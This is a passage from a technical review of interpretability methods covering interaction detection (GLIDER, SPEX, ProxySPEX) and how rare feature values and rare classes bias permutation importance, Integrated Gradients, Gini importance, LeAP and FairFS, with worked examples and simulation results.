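The midr software fits main effects and pair effects together to the model's predictions and reports the share of variation they leave unexplained. For a model that outputs $x_1x_2x_3$, with independent standard normal features, that share would be 100%, so the analyst could at least see that pair effects are not enough.

Neural Interaction Detection uses a network's weights to find interactions instead of testing pairs one by one. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (Tsang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how it trains a network with a penalty that shrinks weak weights, then looks for features with strong weights into the same hidden unit. With $h$ hidden units in the first layer and $d$ features, it checks about $hd$ candidate groups, which can have more than two members. For 256 units and 39 features, that is roughly 10,000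 checks, none of which requires running the model.

Strong weights into a shared unit suggest an interaction but don't prove one. A ReLU unit that is always active only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it creates no interaction between them. Features that don't share a first-layer unit can also interact in a later layer. Janizek and colleagues add that two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, so the method could report different interactions for each network.

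Tsang and colleagues built a system called GLIDER around this detector to study models that predict ad clicks. For one row, GLIDER switches off random features, records the model's predictions for thousands of variants, and trains a small network on them. Neural Interaction Detection then extracts the interactions from the small network. GLIDER repeats this for 1,000 rows and ranks interactions globally by how often they appear. The process took less than an hour on a server with 32 processor cores and two graphics cards.

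The most frequent interaction appeared in 691 of 1,000 rows for Criteo and 525 for Avazu. Counts above 25 for Criteo or 71 for Avazu would be unusual by chance. Avazu's top interaction was between device IP address and hour, which makes sense because the hours are in UTC and users live in different time zones.

Tsang and colleagues then added the interactions to the models as new features, with one category for each sufficiently common combination of values. They used 40 interactions for Criteo and 10 for Avazu, all detected in one model, AutoInt. On Criteo, all five models improved. DeepFM gained the most, with its AUC rising from 0.8079 to 0.8097. Its log loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, fell by 0.0016, and researchers on this dataset consider 0.001 worthwhile. On Avazu, the AUC gains were at most 0.0003, and AutoInt did not improve.

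These gains show that the Criteo interactions help to predict clicks. They are less direct evidence that GLIDER described AutoInt correctly. AutoInt also improved on Criteo when it received the interactions GLIDER had found in it, so it had probably not made full use of them before.

Iterative random forests apply a similar idea to trees. They retrain a forest several times, favouring features that were important in the previous round, and look for features that keep appearing together on the same path through a tree. Two features with only main effects can also share a path, so this method too produces candidates rather than proof. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) reports that the method searched more than a billion possibilities and suggested five genes and gene interactions for a heart-muscle disease, four of which experiments confirmed. Yu helped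 to develop the method.

### Sparse interactions in language models

With 1,000 words even the pairs become expensive, and important interactions may involve four or five words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, get around this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They mask some of the words in a prompt, record the model's output, and write it as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T),$$

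where $S$ is the set of words left unmasked and $T$ runs over all groups of words. Each coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the output depends on whether an odd or even number of the words in $T$ remain.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and those in the same bin add up. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain just one large coefficient. Shifting the masks then flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group, and an error-correcting code recovers the group from the pattern. For 100 words and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, compared with 79 million possible groups.

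Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about longer texts, with inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output under new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score words one at a time. On short inputs, it did about as well as the best indices that go through every group of features. However, explanations score well on this test by working for text with many random gaps, which is an unusual input for a language model. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about the Shapley value, which is computed from inputs that mix actual and baseline feature values.

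In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) include a follow-up test for one of their cases. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the failures mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". They report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little, while replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is the right kind of test because it changes the suspected features together. It would be more convincing with a control that replaces four other words, or only "pulling" and "lever".

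*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the twenty thousand runs for a single explanation about tenfold. It fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked text, using a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before. A tree's coefficients can be calculated exactly, so the method calculates the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set. On four datasets, with between 60 and 512 features per input, the result was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso. With the same limited number of runs, the original SPEX often did no better than the lasso.

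The shortcut relies on a hierarchy. In film reviews and image captions, when a group of words had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one of its words. Part of this pattern follows from the formula rather than from the language models. Suppose the output is 1 only when four particular words are all present. Measured from a fully masked baseline, this is a single four-way interaction. In terms of $F(T)$, it spreads evenly over all 16 subsets of the four words, so it looks perfectly hierarchical.

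Exclusive-or, by contrast, has no hierarchy. Apart from a constant, its only coefficient is for the pair of words. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their boosted trees do worse on functions without a hierarchy. ProxySPEX therefore has the same weakness that made random forests miss pure interactions, and if it finds none, that is weak evidence that the language model has none.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how further training changes language models, supports the assumption that few interactions matter. It found that only a small fraction of interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero. It also lists a faster search that measures interactions from the baseline, as mixed differences do. Kang and colleagues report that this search fails in practice because it amplifies noise. Measuring a four-way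 interaction from the baseline requires adding and subtracting 16 separate outputs, so their errors accumulate, whereas each $F(T)$ is an average over all the masks.

Sanchez and Yu are fairly critical of SPEX, although Yu co-authored it. They grade methods on five levels of evidence and find that SPEX has partial evidence on three and none on the other two. Those two concern whether different users would understand the output the same way and whether it leads to predictions that later experiments confirm. They also note that researchers struggle to interpret combinations of words and that the tests cover only a handful of datasets.

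They also question the comparison with human judgement, because the annotators marked individual sentences rather than interactions between them. On one of the question sets, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer than other interaction indices did, and in one example with 128 sentences it picked out exactly the right three. This agreement shows that SPEX found the relevant sentences, but not whether the model combined them through the interactions SPEX identified.

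## What happens when a feature's values are rare or skewed?

Exclusive-or is symmetric in its two features, but a global ranking of them depends on how often each value occurs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent yes/no features, with $x_1$ equal to 1 in 1% of rows and $x_2$ equal to 1 in half of them. A model computes their exclusive-or, $f = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and predicts the label perfectly. The label is 1 in half of the rows, so the classes are balanced and only $x_1$ is skewed.

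Changing either feature in any row would flip the output, but shuffling a feature changes a row's value only if the row receives a different one. If a feature equals 1 in a share $p$ of rows, shuffling changes its value in a share $2p(1-p)$ of rows, and each changed row becomes an error. The permutation score, measured as the rise in the error rate, is therefore 0.0198 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, a ratio of about 1 to 25.

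With a zero baseline, a feature's Integrated Gradients (IG) score is 1 in rows where it alone equals 1, and 0 elsewhere. Those rows make up 0.5% of the data for $x_1$ and 49.5% for $x_2$, so the average absolute scores are 0.005 and 0.495. With the column means $(0.01, 0.5)$ as the baseline, the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - 0.01)(0.5 - x_2), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - 0.5)(0.99 - x_1).$$

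| Global score | $x_1$ (1% ones) | $x_2$ (50% ones) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, error rate | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 1 to 25 |
| IG, mean baseline | 0.0099 | 0.490 | 1 to 50 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.005 | 0.495 | 1 to 99 |
| IG, zero baseline, $x_1$ recoded as $1 - x_1$ | 0.495 | 0.005 | 99 to 1 |

### Changing the coding

The last row of the table has the same data and predictions as the others, but with $x_1$ recoded, for example from "has the disease" to "does not have the disease", and the model's formula adjusted to match. A zero baseline now means a person with the disease rather than a person without it. The feature therefore differs from its baseline in 99% of data rows instead of 1%, and the ranking reverses.

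Recoding the column does not change permutation importance, because the shuffle still moves the same people's answers around. It doesn't change Integrated Gradients with the mean baseline either, because the recoded column's mean of 0.99 is the same point as 0.01 in the old coding.

IG has a general guarantee of this kind, called affine scale invariance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines this as scores staying the same when someone multiplies a feature by a non-zero constant or adds a constant to it, provided the input, the baseline and the model all change to match. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that among methods that follow a single path without backtracking, only IG both has this property and always gives equal scores to interchangeable features. The guarantee did not apply in the example because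 the baseline stayed at zero when the coding changed.

Images have the same problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) finds that adding a constant shift to the inputs can change IG's scores, depending on the reference point and the type of shift. A simpler score, the gradient multiplied by the input, does change, because the shift in the input carries through to the product.

The guarantee does not cover taking logarithms, a common remedy for long-tailed features. Take the product $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(1,1)$ and input $(9,9)$. The output rises by 80, and IG gives each feature 40. If the analyst replaces $x_1$ with its logarithm and converts the model and baseline correctly, the scores become about 51 for $x_1$ and 29 for $x_2$. A straight path in the logarithm is curved in the original units, so $x_1$ stays low for most of the path, which reduces the gradient for $x_2$.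 If the features did not interact, the scores would not change, because each would depend only on its own feature. Permutation importance stays the same under any one-to-one recoding that leaves the predictions unchanged.

In practice, people rescale their data before training, which also changes the network they end up with. Koenen and Wright tested the effect of this in simulations with 12 equally strong single-feature effects and no interactions. For continuous features, they compared no scaling, division by the largest absolute value, and z-scores, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. For categorical features with 4 or 12 levels, they compared four encodings, including label encoding, which numbers the categories, and one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes/no column. They trained 200 networks per setting and again correlated each feature's scores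 with its true effect.

With a zero baseline, the scores were less accurate and less stable when the data were unscaled or divided by the maximum, and they worsened further as the effects became more complex. Label encoding caused similar problems. Using the feature means as the baseline mostly fixed these problems. For z-scored data, the two baselines are the same because each feature's mean is zero.

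The networks predicted about equally well under all three scalings, so differences in fit don't explain the result for continuous features. With 12 categories, however, the networks explained 48% of the variance with one-hot encoding and only 37% with label encoding, so part of any difference in scores between the encodings may come from the difference in fit.

It is a little surprising that the baseline had any effect. If a network computes a sum of single-feature functions, changing the baseline adds a constant to each feature's scores, which leaves the correlation unchanged. So the networks must have learned some interactions that were not in the data, and these affected the scores more with the zero baseline than with the mean baseline.

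These simulations contain no rare values or long tails, since the categories were equally common and the continuous features were normally distributed. Correlation also ignores the size of the scores, which determines a ranking. A smaller example by Koenen and Wright shows how the baseline affects size. Two features have the same weight and spread, but their means are 0 and 2. For a network that learned the formula exactly, their average absolute scores would be about 0.8 and 2.0 with a zero baseline, and both would be about 0.8 with the mean as the baseline.

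### Long tails

A single extreme value can dominate a permutation score. Suppose a model predicts perfectly by summing independent features, each with weight 1. One feature has 1,000 values, of which 999 follow a standard normal distribution and one equals 100.

| Score of the feature | Without the extreme value | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, squared error | 2.0 | 22 |
| Permutation, absolute error | 1.13 | 1.33 |
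| Average absolute IG, zero baseline | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Under squared error, about 20 of the feature's score of 22 comes from two rows: the one that lost the extreme value in the shuffle and the one that received it. A new sample without an extreme value would give a score near 2, so the feature's rank could change a lot even though the model hadn't. Absolute error and IG are much less sensitive to extreme values because they don't square the difference.

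Long tails cause a different problem for IG because they pull the mean away from typical rows. If the logarithm of company revenue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean revenue is higher than that of 77% of companies. With the mean as the baseline, revenue would get a negative score in those 77% of rows, even if higher revenue always raised the prediction. These scores are correct relative to the mean, but they may surprise someone who thinks of the baseline as an ordinary company. With the median as the baseline, only half the rows would get negative scores.

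### How many rows carry the score

Rare values also make permutation scores noisy. If a yes/no feature equals 1 in only ten of 10,000 rows, shuffling it usually moves those ten values to ten other rows, so about twenty rows change. The loss on the other 9,980 stays the same.

Suppose the prediction flips whenever this feature changes, and noisy labels make the original prediction right in only 60% of rows. On average, twelve of the twenty changed rows become errors and eight become correct, so the shuffle adds four errors. The standard deviation is about 4.4, so the score would be zero or negative in roughly a quarter of datasets. If the feature equaled 1 in half the rows, the same effect would add about 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 70.

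More shuffles remove only part of the noise. Each shuffle gives the rare value to a different ten rows, so the noise from those rows averages out. The noise from the ten rows that lose the value remains, because they are the same rows every time. Even after thousands of shuffles, the standard deviation would be about 3.1. Averaging over every possible pairing of rows, as Fisher and colleagues do, has the same limit. Only more data would reduce the standard deviation further.

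IG uses no labels, so it avoids this source of noise. But with a zero baseline, the rare feature's global score still comes from only ten rows.

### Rare genetic variants

Geneticists ran into this problem early because their features, single-letter DNA variants called SNPs, differ widely in how common the rarer letter is. In 2010, Calle and Urrea found that Gini importance gave more stable rankings than permutation importance and recommended it. Nicodemus replied in 2011 that the rankings were stable because Gini importance was biased, ranking common variants high and rare ones low whichever sample it used.

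Boulesteix, Bender and colleagues (2011), in *Random forest Gini importance favors SNPs with large minor allele frequency*, tested this on simulated data. Each dataset had 200 independent SNPs, with 50 at each of four frequencies of the rarer letter. In one set of simulations, no SNP affected the disease. In another, eight did. Four had a strong effect, where each copy of the rarer letter tripled the odds of disease, and four had a moderate one, where each copy multiplied the odds by 1.5. These are the median scores for 500 people, with the permutation scores multiplied by 100,000:

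| Frequency of the rarer letter | Gini, no effect | Gini, strong effect | Permutation, no effect | Permutation, moderate effect | Permutation, strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.58 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.2 | 88 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 3.0 | −1.8 | 9.3 | 246 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 5.9 | −3.4 | 36 | 670 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 7.7 | −3.2 | 47 | 909 |

Among SNPs with no effect, the most common have more than three times the Gini importance of the rarest, while permutation importance stays near zero at all frequencies. Gini's bias is large enough to hide real effects. In the simulations with eight relevant SNPs, an irrelevant SNP with an allele frequency of 40% had a median Gini score of 1.6, slightly above the 1.5 of a rare SNP with a strong effect.

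The bias comes mostly from splits near the bottom of the trees. In the first split of a tree trained on 10,000 people, SNPs of all four frequencies had about the same chance of selection. Further down, each branch contains fewer people, and often they all have the same version of a rare SNP, so the tree cannot split on it. It can still split on common SNPs, which gain importance from splits that only fit noise. A larger dataset doesn't remove the bias because trees keep splitting until the branches are small. With 10,000 people, Gini importance ranked every SNP at 40% above every SNP at 5%, regardless of their effects.

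Permutation importance avoids the bias because it measures errors on people the tree did not train on, and splitting on noise doesn't improve predictions for them. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) repeated the test with ten irrelevant SNPs and a million simulations and found the same contrast. Permutation scores were centred on zero at every frequency, although large positive values were somewhat more likely than large negative ones.

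Their correction for Gini importance gives each tree shuffled copies of the SNPs along with the originals. Whenever a tree splits on a copy, the method subtracts the gain from the original SNP's importance. Because this only cancels credit for fitting noise, it should not be expected to raise a rare SNP with a real effect to the importance of a common one. On a dataset with 380,157 SNPs, the corrected method took about nine minutes, compared with six hours for permutation importance.

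Permutation importance also gives higher scores to common SNPs among those with real effects. The strong effect scores 88 at a frequency of 5% and 909 at 40%, about ten times as much. Part of the reason, as in the exclusive-or example, is that a shuffle changes fewer values when the SNP is rare. If people's two copies are independent, it changes the SNP of 18% of people at the lower frequency and 61% at the higher one. That is only a 3.5-fold difference, so other causes must contribute, such as rare SNPs being used less often for splits in the forest. Boulesteix and colleagues saw a similar pattern after replacing the trees with logistic regressions, which are weighted sums passed through an S-shaped curve, so trees are not the whole explanation.

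The SNP with a moderate effect at 5% frequency shows the sampling noise. Its median score of 2.2 is well within the range for irrelevant SNPs at the same frequency, half of which scored between −13 and 9.4.

### Sparse features in a search engine

Recommender systems contain more extreme cases. Bilibili, a video company, ranks search results with a model that has more than 500 features. Many are extremely sparse, with the same default value in almost every row. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeAP* that shuffling a feature that is at its default 99% of the time mostly swaps defaults for defaults. The error barely rises, so engineers prune a feature that carries useful information about unusual cases.

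LeAP learns which features to keep while the model trains. Each feature gets a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model receives the mixture

$$\tilde x_i = g_i x_i + (1 - g_i)x'_i,$$

where $x'_i$ is a shuffled value from the same batch of rows. At 1 the model sees the real feature, and at 0 it sees only the shuffled one. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty $\lambda_i g_i$ for each feature, which pushes gates towards 0 unless the real values reduce the loss enough. The penalty adapts to the feature:

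$$\lambda_i = \alpha\,\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average distance between a feature's original and shuffled values, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer chooses.

The exclusive-or example shows what this does. The distance is 0.0198 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, the same as their permutation scores. If the model is fixed, the loss is squared error and only one gate is below 1, mixing in shuffled values raises the loss by $(1-g_i)^2\Delta_i$. The total is smallest at

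$$g_i = 1 - \frac{\lambda_i}{2\Delta_i},$$

or at 0 if this is negative. A uniform penalty of 0.04 would close the gate of $x_1$ completely and leave the gate of $x_2$ at 0.96. With LeAP's penalty, $\Delta_i$ cancels, and both gates settle at $1 - \alpha/2$. The penalty therefore does correct for rarity here.

Huang and colleagues also state a theorem that the gate of any sufficiently useful feature moves all the way to 1 if the loss is a convex function of the gate. The proof wrongly assumes that an inequality between two functions also holds between their slopes. The exclusive-or model with $\alpha = 0.5$ is a counterexample, because it meets the theorem's conditions but both gates stop at 0.75. The gates did separate on a dataset of film ratings, where three ended up between 0.76 and 1 and the other six near 0.

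Huang and colleagues used Bilibili's own data to compare LeAP with permutation importance and with LeAP-Base, a version of LeAP that penalises every gate equally. The table shows how much a version of AUC changed after pruning. The researchers consider a change of 0.001 significant.

| Dimensions pruned | Permutation | LeAP-Base | LeAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | −0.0001 | none | none |
| About 1,900 | −0.003 | −0.0002 | none |
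| About 2,500 | not reported | −0.001 | none |
| About 3,600 | not reported | −0.02 | none |
| About 5,100 | not reported | not reported | −0.0003 |

Bilibili then removed the 3,600 dimensions from its live system and found no change in its main business metrics over several weeks of testing on users. This is good evidence that the company did not need those inputs.

The comparison with LeAP is much weaker evidence that sparsity misleads permutation importance. Shuffling 500 features one at a time was so slow that Huang and colleagues ran permutation importance on a 1% sample of the data, while both versions of LeAP used all of it. They attribute permutation's poor result to the small sample. The methods also differ in that LeAP learns all its gates together during training.

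The comparison between LeAP and LeAP-Base is fairer because both used the full data, but the adaptive penalty has two effects at once. It penalizes sparse features less, and it penalizes wide vectors more because their shuffled values are further from the originals. Fourteen vectors of 256 numbers would account for nearly all of the 3,600 dimensions, so LeAP's advantage could come mainly from finding useless wide vectors. A list of the features each method removed, with how often each was active, would help settle this.

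Huang and colleagues switched the adaptive penalty off in their tests on four public datasets, so those results don't show whether it helps. The basic gates worked well without it. On Criteo, with a quarter of the features kept, LeAP reached an AUC of 0.7841, compared with 0.7717 for SHARK, a faster method related to permutation importance.

### Is a low score for a rare feature wrong?

If the goal is good average performance, a feature that matters in few rows should score low. In the exclusive-or example, a model without $x_1$ does best by assuming that $x_1$ is always 0, which gives the wrong answer in 1% of rows. A model without $x_2$ can do no better than guess, and it is wrong in half the rows, so an engineer who can keep only one of the two columns should keep $x_2$. These error rates are in a ratio of 1 to 50, while the permutation importances are in a ratio of 1 to 25, so permutation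 importance if anything overstates the rare feature's relative importance.

Boulesteix and colleagues don't decide whether this preference is a bias. They argue that bias has a clear meaning for irrelevant features, which should all score the same, but that there is no agreement on what a relevant feature's score should measure. Geneticists often expect the top-ranked SNPs to be those most strongly associated with a disease, and for that purpose a score that also depends on frequency is misleading.

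*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applies SHAP to a model that predicts people's risk of death and finds that the SHAP scores for many medical tests have long right tails. A test with little global importance can therefore matter a great deal for the few people whose result is far out of range. These rare effects always raised the predicted risk, presumably because abnormal results can signal many causes of early death but few causes of unusually long life. The paper plots one dot per person for each feature, so that readers can see how large an effect is and how many people it applies to.

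SHAP's documentation page *beeswarm plot* notes that the chart's default order, by average absolute score, puts less emphasis on rare but large effects. It suggests sorting by the largest absolute score instead. For IG with a zero baseline, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would then tie at 1. But a maximum depends on a single row, so one typing error could move a feature to the top.

Another option is to average only over rows where the feature is active, meaning that it equals 1. This turns out to be less neutral than it sounds:

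| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, active rows | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| IG with zero baseline, active rows | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| IG with mean baseline, active rows | 0.495 | 0.490 |
| Permutation, rows that the shuffle changed | 1 | 1 |

When restricted to active rows, permutation importance scores the rare feature $x_1$ higher than the common feature $x_2$, because shuffling replaces almost all of $x_1$'s 1s with 0s but only half of $x_2$'s. IG with a zero baseline scores $x_2$ higher, because an active feature scores 0 whenever the other is also active, and $x_1$ is seldom active when $x_2$ is. Restricting permutation importance to active rows also makes it depend on the coding. Recoding $x_1$ as $1 - x_1$ makes it active in 99% of rows and lowers its permutation importance from 0.99 to 0.01.

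Counting only the rows that the shuffle changed avoids both problems. This is equivalent to dividing the usual score by the share of changed rows, and it gives the two features of exclusive-or equal scores, which fits the function. LeAP's penalty makes nearly the same adjustment but divides by distance instead.

But the division also magnifies the noise. In the earlier example with 10,000 rows, the rare feature's score would become 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the common feature's would be 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.014. Suppose there are also 1,000 useless features that are just as rare, and that changing any one of them flips the model's prediction, for better or worse with equal probability. The highest-scoring of these would typically score about 0.7, above both the rare and the common feature. An analyst who uses the adjusted score therefore needs to report how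 many rows it comes from and leave out features with too few.

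## What happens when one class is rare?

A feature that identifies a rare class perfectly can still get a very low permutation score. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and a feature equals 1 for exactly those payments and 0 for the rest. A model that outputs this feature is always right. Shuffling changes the feature's value in 1.98% of rows, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9802 and the feature scores 0.0198. But after the shuffle, the model catches only 1% of the fraud, no better than flagging payments at random.

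Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes. After the shuffle, the model correctly classifies about 1% of the fraudulent payments and 99% of the legitimate ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The feature's importance score is now 0.5, about 25 times its score under ordinary accuracy, although the model, data and shuffle are the same.

Both numbers are correct. Accuracy weights every row equally, and a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate, so losing the only useful feature lowers accuracy only slightly. Balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, so one missed fraud counts as much as 99 false alarms. An analyst who knows the real costs of the two mistakes can use those costs as the loss instead.

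The choice of metric can reverse a permutation importance ranking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. Shuffling feature A makes the model miss 60 more frauds and raise 20 more false alarms. Shuffling feature B makes it miss 5 more frauds and raise 100 more false alarms. B ranks higher under accuracy, scoring 0.0105 to A's 0.0080, but A ranks higher under balanced accuracy, scoring 0.301 to B's 0.030. A also ranks higher if a missed fraud costs as much as 20 false alarms, because shuffling A then costs as much as 1,220 false alarms and shuffling B as much as 200.

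Accuracy and balanced accuracy can also miss a useful feature because they need yes/no predictions. Software usually predicts the rare class only if its estimated probability is above 0.5. For example, a feature might equal 1 in 10% of rows, with a fraud risk of 5.5% in those rows and 0.5% in the rest. The risk is 11 times higher when the feature is 1, but both probabilities are far below 0.5. The model therefore predicts "legitimate" for every row before and after the shuffle, and the feature's permutation importance is exactly zero.

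AUC doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive row gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half.

| Permutation score measured as the fall in | Perfect indicator of fraud | Feature with risks of 5.5% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.0198 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.227 |
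| AUC | 0.5 | 0.227 |

The last two rows agree because AUC equals balanced accuracy whenever a model has only two possible outputs and the threshold lies between them. Log loss also gives the second feature a nonzero score because it uses the predicted probabilities directly, but it weights every example equally, and the score is only 0.011.

### Permutation importance in random forests

Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, explain why the usual permutation importance score fails when a forest learns from data with a rare class. The trees predict the common class almost everywhere, and predict the rare class only for rows with a very specific pattern of values. Shuffling one feature seldom creates that pattern in rows from the common class, so their predictions hardly change. Shuffling often destroys the pattern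 in rows from the rare class, but there are few such rows, and the trees already misclassify most of them.

In data with 500 rows and a 5% minority, separate scores for the two classes showed that errors rose much more in the rare class than in the common one. But the overall score closely followed the common class, which supplied 95% of the rows.

To fix this, they replace the error rate with AUC. For each tree, they calculate the AUC on rows the tree did not train on, shuffle a feature, and record how far the AUC falls. They leave out trees whose test rows all belong to one class, because AUC is undefined without both.

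To compare the two scores, they simulated data with 65 independent, normally distributed features. Fifteen differed between the classes, five each by 1, 0.75 and 0.5 standard deviations, and the other 50 were noise. The rare class made up between 1% and 50% of the rows, and there were 100, 500 or 1,000 rows in total. For each combination they generated 100 datasets and fitted forests of 1,000 trees. They judged each ranking by how often a relevant feature scored above a noise feature, so 0.5 means no better than chance. (This is also an AUC, but it measures the ranking of features rather than of rows.)

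With balanced classes, the usual score and the AUC version did about equally well. Both got worse as one class became rarer, but the usual score got worse faster. With 500 rows and a 1% minority, the usual score did no better than chance at separating relevant features from noise. The AUC version could still separate them, even though the rare class had only five rows and a typical tree would have about two of those to test on.

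With 1,000 rows, a minority class of 10% hardly affected either score, but with 100 rows it made both considerably worse. Strong effects were much easier to find than weak ones. Even with 100 rows, both scores identified nearly all of the strongest features when the rare class made up 20% of the data. The class ratio alone is therefore a poor guide, because the number of rows in the rare class also matters.

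The simulation can't fully separate these two causes, because making a class rarer at a fixed sample size also leaves fewer examples of it. But both scores came from the same kind of forest on the same data, so the gap between them is good evidence that the error metric matters.

Janitza and colleagues also used real data on RNA editing in plants, a process that changes single letters in a cell's copy of a gene. The data covered 2,613 sites, half of them edited, and had 43 features. They added a shuffled copy of each feature as noise, then discarded edited sites at random to create an imbalance. When edited sites were at least 40% of the data, both scores ranked every real feature above every copy. At 30%, the AUC version identified more of the real features, and its advantage was largest between 15% and 5%.

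The AUC version also did better than an error-rate score calculated only on the rare class. But averaging the error rates of the two classes would probably have worked about as well as AUC. Janitza and colleagues grew their trees as deep as possible, so most final branches would contain a single class and a tree would output 0 or 1. For such outputs, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which is one minus the average of the two error rates.

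Changing the metric does not change the trees, so if a forest has learned almost nothing about the rare class, shuffling a feature can do little to worsen its predictions for that class. The new metric also makes each rare row count for more, which adds noise. With ten positive rows in a test set, getting one more of them wrong lowers balanced accuracy by 0.05. Janitza and colleagues accept that the error-rate version suits someone who wants to know how much the error rate would rise, but they recommend their own version for finding features that distinguish the classes.

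### Averages and baselines in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) uses neither labels nor an error metric, but a global IG score averages over rows, and most rows come from the common class. For the perfect indicator of fraud, with the feature's mean of 0.01 as the baseline, IG gives 0.99 to each fraudulent payment and −0.01 to each legitimate one. The average absolute score is 0.0198 over all payments, but 0.5 when averaged within each class first and then over the two classes. Permutation importance gives the same two values under accuracy and balanced accuracy, respectively.

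Reporting a separate average for each class is an easy improvement and needs no extra runs of the model. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) averages the size of the IG scores within each class to get one importance profile per class. A feature that matters only for a rare disease then appears in that disease's profile, even if it would be near the bottom of a ranking over all patients.

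The baseline raises a harder question. When 99% of payments are legitimate, an average payment looks legitimate too. Suppose the model's output is 0.005 for the average payment, 0.002 for a typical legitimate payment and 0.9 for a fraudulent one. By completeness, the IG scores add up to −0.003 for the legitimate payment and 0.895 for the fraudulent one. This is fine for explaining why the model flagged a payment. It is not much help in explaining why the model considers another payment safe, because the baseline is already safe. (Individual scores for the legitimate payment can still be large, but they have to cancel almost completely.)

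Wang and colleagues argue that importance scores are biased when the network already places the baseline in one class. On the Criteo dataset, their network for predicting advertising clicks outputs 0.293 when every feature has its mean value, well below the decision boundary of 0.5. They argue that non-clicks close to this baseline then look uninformative, so the scores depend too much on the clicks.

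It is less clear that 0.5 is the right target. 

With no information about a user, the best estimate of the probability of a click is the overall click rate. That rate is roughly a quarter in Criteo, so an output of 0.293 is close to a prediction made with no information. The gap between 0.5 and the overall rate is wider for rarer classes. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a payment with a 50% chance of fraud has 99 times the average odds, so an output of 0.5 is far from uninformative. A baseline with an output of 0.5 is instead suited to explaining which features put a row on one side of the decision boundary. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, which is suited to explaining why the model detected something at all.

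### FairFS

FairFS, Wang and colleagues' method for choosing which features to keep, changes both the baseline and what the gradients measure. Click-prediction networks turn each feature's value into an embedding, a short list of learned numbers. FairFS gives each row its own baseline, the average of the embeddings of all the features in that row, and uses it for every feature. If a row has three features with embeddings $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$, each gets the baseline $(1,1)$.

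FairFS then moves from the row's embeddings to this baseline in equal steps, calculates the gradient of the loss at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance. This is in effect IG applied to the loss. Wang and colleagues show why the averaging matters with the loss $x^2 + 3$, which changes by 9 between $x = 3$ and a baseline of 0. Older methods that use only the gradient at the input would multiply a slope of 6 by a distance of 3 and get 18. The average slope between the two points is 3, which gives the correct change of 9.

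Using the loss also makes IG scores less likely to cancel when they are added up over rows. A useful feature raises the output for clicks and lowers it for non-clicks, so its signed scores on the output can cancel. It lowers the loss in both cases, so its scores on the loss tend to have the same sign. But FairFS adds up the loss over all rows without weighting the classes, so although it changes the baseline, it doesn't correct for clicks being rarer.

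The theory behind the baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues want a baseline that lies on the decision boundary and is as close to the row as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde E}\ \lVert E - \tilde E\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde E) = D_b,$$

where $E$ holds the row's embeddings, $\tilde E$ the baseline's, and $D_b$ is the output at the boundary. They point out that $D_b$ shifts when non-clicks outnumber clicks, then assume balanced classes so that they can set it to zero on the log-odds scale. This assumes away the imbalance that the baseline is meant to address. They also assume a two-layer network, and they finally replace the solution with the average embedding because it is cheaper. Nothing guarantees that this average lies on the boundary.

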